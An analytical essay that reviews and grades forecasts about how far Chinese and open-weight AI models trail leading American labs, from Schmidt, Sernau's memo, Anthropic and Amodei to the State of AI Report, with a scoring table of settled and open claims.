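A two-year lag was about right for an earlier generation of models. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a 2023 interview in Asterisk, Jeffrey Ding described a report he had co-written, which found that Chinese labs took a year and a half to two years to match OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3. Anyone who applied that figure to the next generation assumed that the lag would stay the same, just as Chinese companies were putting much more effort into language models.

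### Schmidt changes his mind

Before the 2024 election, Schmidt told TIME that he had just visited China and thought it was two to three years behind. In the May 2024 interview, which CEOInterviews transcribed, he called a lead of that size "an eternity" and expected it to last for a while.

By November, Eric Schmidt had reversed his view. Mao and Patel (2024), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*, reported that he told a Harvard audience the United States was falling behind. In a separate interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he admitted that his old estimate was wrong and said that new Chinese models had caught up or were very close.

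Schmidt's first estimate, a two-year lead, was probably far too high, because a lead that long can hardly disappear in six months. The follower would have to make 30 months of progress in that time, 24 to close the gap and six to match the leader's own progress, which is five times the leader's pace. Schmidt's second estimate was too low, because Chinese models have never been less than four months behind by Epoch AI's measure.

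His policy advice changed less than his estimates. In May he warned that early regulation could hold America back, and in November he complained that America doesn't subsidise key industries as China does. He told the Harvard audience that being first to AGI would matter because "even small differences, like a few months, can get amplified". If a gap of a few months can matter that much, America has to hurry whether it is three years ahead or slightly behind.

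### The Google memo

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, wrote an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", an investor's term for an advantage that competitors can't easily overcome. According to Fortune (2023), Sernau thought Google was losing its edge to open models such as Meta's LLaMA rather than to OpenAI. After the memo leaked, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

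Open models haven't outcompeted Google, which took first place on Epoch's index in March 2025. No open-weight model has ever led that index. Meta, whose model inspired much of the memo, no longer makes the best American open-weight model.

Yet Sernau was right that neither Google nor OpenAI had a secure lead. Since GPT-4, the median top-ranked model has held first place for about seven weeks. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described OpenAI as "playing catch-up" with Anthropic despite its early lead with ChatGPT. The article also said that OpenAI had been heading towards a valuation of $852 billion in March, so investors evidently thought it had some protection against rivals. That could be its customers or its access to chips, since a rival wouldn't gain either by matching its model.

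Supporters of closed models predicted the opposite. In a statement for a US Senate forum in 2023, Schmidt reported that they expected greater resources to put closed models ahead of open ones within two to three years. Their forecast has held up better, but it was a fairly safe one because GPT-4 was already ahead.

### Anthropic's pitch to investors

Anthropic made the clearest forecast of a permanent lead in a 2023 fundraising presentation, which predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Amadori and colleagues quote this prediction and credit the news site TechCrunch with the original report. Fast Company Middle East also reported that TechCrunch had seen the presentation, and that Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years.

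It is too early to judge this forecast, because it concerns the models that will follow those of 2025 and 2026. The evidence so far is against a single company pulling ahead of all the others. OpenAI lost ground to Anthropic in 2026, and Google briefly overtook Anthropic that autumn.

But Anthropic's prediction was about "companies", so it could still hold if a small group moved out of everyone else's reach while its members kept overtaking one another. In that case, the most important outsider is Moonshot, which started only in 2023 and was 64 days behind when it published Kimi K3.1 Pro. For Anthropic to be right, that gap would have to become too large to close within the next few generations of models.

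### Amodei's forecast for 2026 and 2027

In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that making it would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, the world would be "bipolar", with both the United States and China having such AI. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, "at least temporarily".

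Nobody can score this forecast before the end of 2027, and it may be difficult even then, partly because American chip policy keeps changing. In January 2026 the government was moving to let NVIDIA sell H200 chips to China, a decision Amodei called "crazy" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). In November the government restricted China's access to rented chips abroad.

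The word "temporarily" also makes the forecast hard to judge. If American companies build such AI first and Chinese companies follow seven months later, the United States will have held it alone for seven months. Amodei could reasonably call that the unipolar world he described, and his critics could just as reasonably say that China caught up. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the critical period would come in 2026, 2027 or "at the latest, 2030", which at least sets a deadline for the forecast.

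The essay also makes a smaller prediction that is easier to check. Amodei thought several companies could make good reasoning models in early 2025 only because the method was new and still cheap to use, and he expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as companies spent more on it. Nearly two years later, several companies can still make them, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the leaders at release than R1 had been.

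Amodei also guessed that leading American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and he expected the gap to grow greatly. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025, more than Alibaba planned to spend over three years. This suggests that the gap in resources has widened as Amodei expected. Chinese models still compete with American ones, however.

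His description of the situation then was more accurate than either forecast. He said DeepSeek's V3 performed close to American models 7 to 10 months older, which fits the eight-month lag that American government testers later measured for its successor, V4 Pro.

### Forecasts that the gap would close

Other forecasters were too early in expecting followers to catch up. The lag of open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking since mid-2024, and Dborin (2026) extended that trend in a straight line to get the date in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. On that date, the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind on a related index.

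Dborin didn't believe the trend line either. When he repeated the calculation for 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. Most of the improvement came from coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. The lag had grown moderately on most other tests.

The gap in scores is another reason to be cautious about extrapolating. Stanford found that Chinese models had nearly matched US models on two key benchmarks after trailing by double digits, according to Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025). In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap from nine to two per cent in 13 months. At that rate, the gap would have closed in another four months. A year later, Stanford's next report put it at 2.7 per cent.

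Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap in 2026 at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. Chan's estimate that spring was "several months or more", and the measurement of V4 Pro published in May found a gap of eight months. A reader's idea of the race would have depended heavily on which estimate they saw.

Even careful forecasters can grade their predictions about AI leads too generously. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, makes around ten forecasts a year and grades them publicly. In 2025 it predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. Its *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, from July 2026, said that the result should cover broad ability and that a "narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". Kimi K3 then took first place on a leaderboard for website coding, but the report's *AI predictions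 for 2027* lists the forecast as a hit.

By the July standard, the forecast was a miss. Changing that one grade would lower the score for the 2025 forecasts from 45 to 35 per cent, counting partial successes as half. The score for all 69 forecasts graded since 2018 would fall only from 57 to 56 per cent.

### Forecasts that are still open

Analysts and Chinese developers have made more cautious predictions that can't be checked for years. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), Recorded Future estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones and judged that China was unlikely to pass the United States for any sustained period by 2030. It said Chinese models might do better at times and in certain sectors, which fits Kimi K3's success in website coding.

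At a conference in early 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20 per cent chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years (The Decoder, *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*). Tang Jie of Zhipu warned there that the gap with American companies might be widening, because they had many unreleased models (eWeek, *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*).

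The table scores the forecasts and estimates as of early December 2026. "Open" includes predictions without a clear deadline.

| Who and when | Claim | What happened | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sernau, April 2023 | Google and OpenAI have no moat, and open models are taking Google's edge | Open models still trail, but no company has kept first place for long | Open; half right so far |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Makers of the best 2025/26 models will be out of reach | Leaders still overtake one another, and the best open model is about three months behind | Open; doubtful |
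| Raimondo, December 2023 | China is a couple of years behind | R1 passed the models of that date in under 14 months | Wrong for models; less clear for chips |
| Tsai, April 2024 | China is two years behind | R1 did so in under 10 months | Wrong |
| Schmidt, May 2024 | China is two to three years behind | R1 did so in under 9 months | Wrong |
| Schmidt, November 2024 | The United States is falling behind | No Chinese model has led Epoch's index | Wrong |
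| State of AI Report, 2024 | An open model will beat o1 on a range of reasoning tests | R1 did, by less than one percentage point on three tests | Right |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Several companies can make good reasoning models only for a short time | Chinese reasoning models are closer to the leaders than before | Open; wrong so far |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Chip supply will decide whether China also has powerful AI in 2026–2027 | Chip rules have changed repeatedly | Open |
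| Recorded Future, May 2025 | China is unlikely to pass the United States for long by 2030 | American models still lead | Open; on course |
| State of AI Report, 2025 | A Chinese lab will lead a major leaderboard | Kimi K3 led one for website coding | Right only by a loose standard |
| Lin, early 2026 | Under 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company passes OpenAI or Anthropic in three to five years | None has yet | Open |
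| Dborin's trend line, June 2026 | Open models will catch up on 3 December 2026 | They were 93 days behind | Wrong, as Dborin expected |

### What the wrong forecasts have in common

The forecasters who were wrong mostly assumed that one observation would continue to hold. The "two years behind" claims probably relied on the slow Chinese response to GPT-3. Schmidt's November 2024 forecast relied on a few weeks of impressive Chinese releases. The trend line for open-weight models relied on a single index that had improved much faster than most similar indices.

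A forecast that open-weight models would stay 3.5 months behind, Epoch's average up to October 2025, would have done better, missing by only about two weeks on 3 December 2026. The small error was partly due to luck and partly to a difference between indexes. If Dborin's line had reached zero a month earlier, just before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the actual lag would have been about six months, and this forecast would have missed by almost three.

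Forecasts can also fail because they are early. The State of AI Report says its misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2021 it predicted that Anthropic would establish itself as a third pole of AGI research within a year, and in 2022 it graded this "Not yet". Anthropic's prediction about the makers of the best models might also turn out to be early, especially if AI research speeds up as much as the company expects.

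### Who benefits from the claim

Abiri argues that the belief in a durable lead survives because it gives companies a reason to ask for less oversight and gives politicians a simple story. Some of these forecasts were made in circumstances that fit this argument. Anthropic made its forecast while seeking investment, and Raimondo made hers while asking Congress for more money to enforce export controls.

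However, many people who want money or freedom from regulation say the lead is about to disappear. A government has more reason to act if a lead might not last, although investors want to hear that it will. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Defence companies used the same fear to argue for more military AI, and the Defense Department's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

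Anthropic told investors in 2023 that the leaders in AI would soon be too far ahead to catch. In its 2026 policy paper, it warned that Chinese models were close and that America needed to defend its advantage. The two statements may be consistent, because DeepSeek had shown in the meantime how quickly a follower could move, and Anthropic might believe that a lead becomes permanent only if governments restrict chips and distillation. Still, each statement supported what Anthropic was asking of its audience.

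Tsai had no obvious reason to flatter Alibaba's American competitors, yet he gave the same figure as Raimondo. This suggests that their error came from the same outdated picture rather than from self-interest. However, Tsai was also explaining how American restrictions affected Chinese companies, and a large gap made those restrictions look more harmful, so he may have had his own reason to overstate it.

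One can nearly always find a motive of this kind. Amodei had a commercial reason to exaggerate Anthropic's lead, but he accurately estimated DeepSeek's lag. He was also arguing for export controls, and a close Chinese rival helped his case. Abiri's argument for regulation is stronger if leads are short, and he chose a measure on which the gap had nearly closed. A motive is a good reason to give a statement less weight and look for independent measurements. It doesn't show that the statement is false, so Anthropic's prediction may still prove right, whatever the company wanted from its investors.

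### A small and selected record

Only seven of the 13 claims in the table are settled, four of them by the release of DeepSeek's R1 alone. If DeepSeek had released R1 a year later, Raimondo and Tsai might have looked roughly right. The 13 claims also come from only ten people or organisations, including both Anthropic and its chief executive.

These forecasts are also not a random sample of what people expected. The Google memo and Anthropic's presentation were private documents that became public because somebody found them interesting enough to leak. Journalists are more likely to quote a former head of Google who thinks China has suddenly overtaken America than an analyst who expects the gap to stay at about six months. The record therefore probably makes forecasters as a whole look less accurate than they were.

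The settled claims also all concern a period when people still did most of the research at the leading companies. They are good evidence against trusting a confident number from an executive or an official, but much weaker evidence about whether a lead would last once AI does that research. The State of AI Report's forecasts for 2027 are more relevant to that question. The report predicts that an autonomous team of AIs will beat human-led model research given equal time and compute, and that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading company's closed model.
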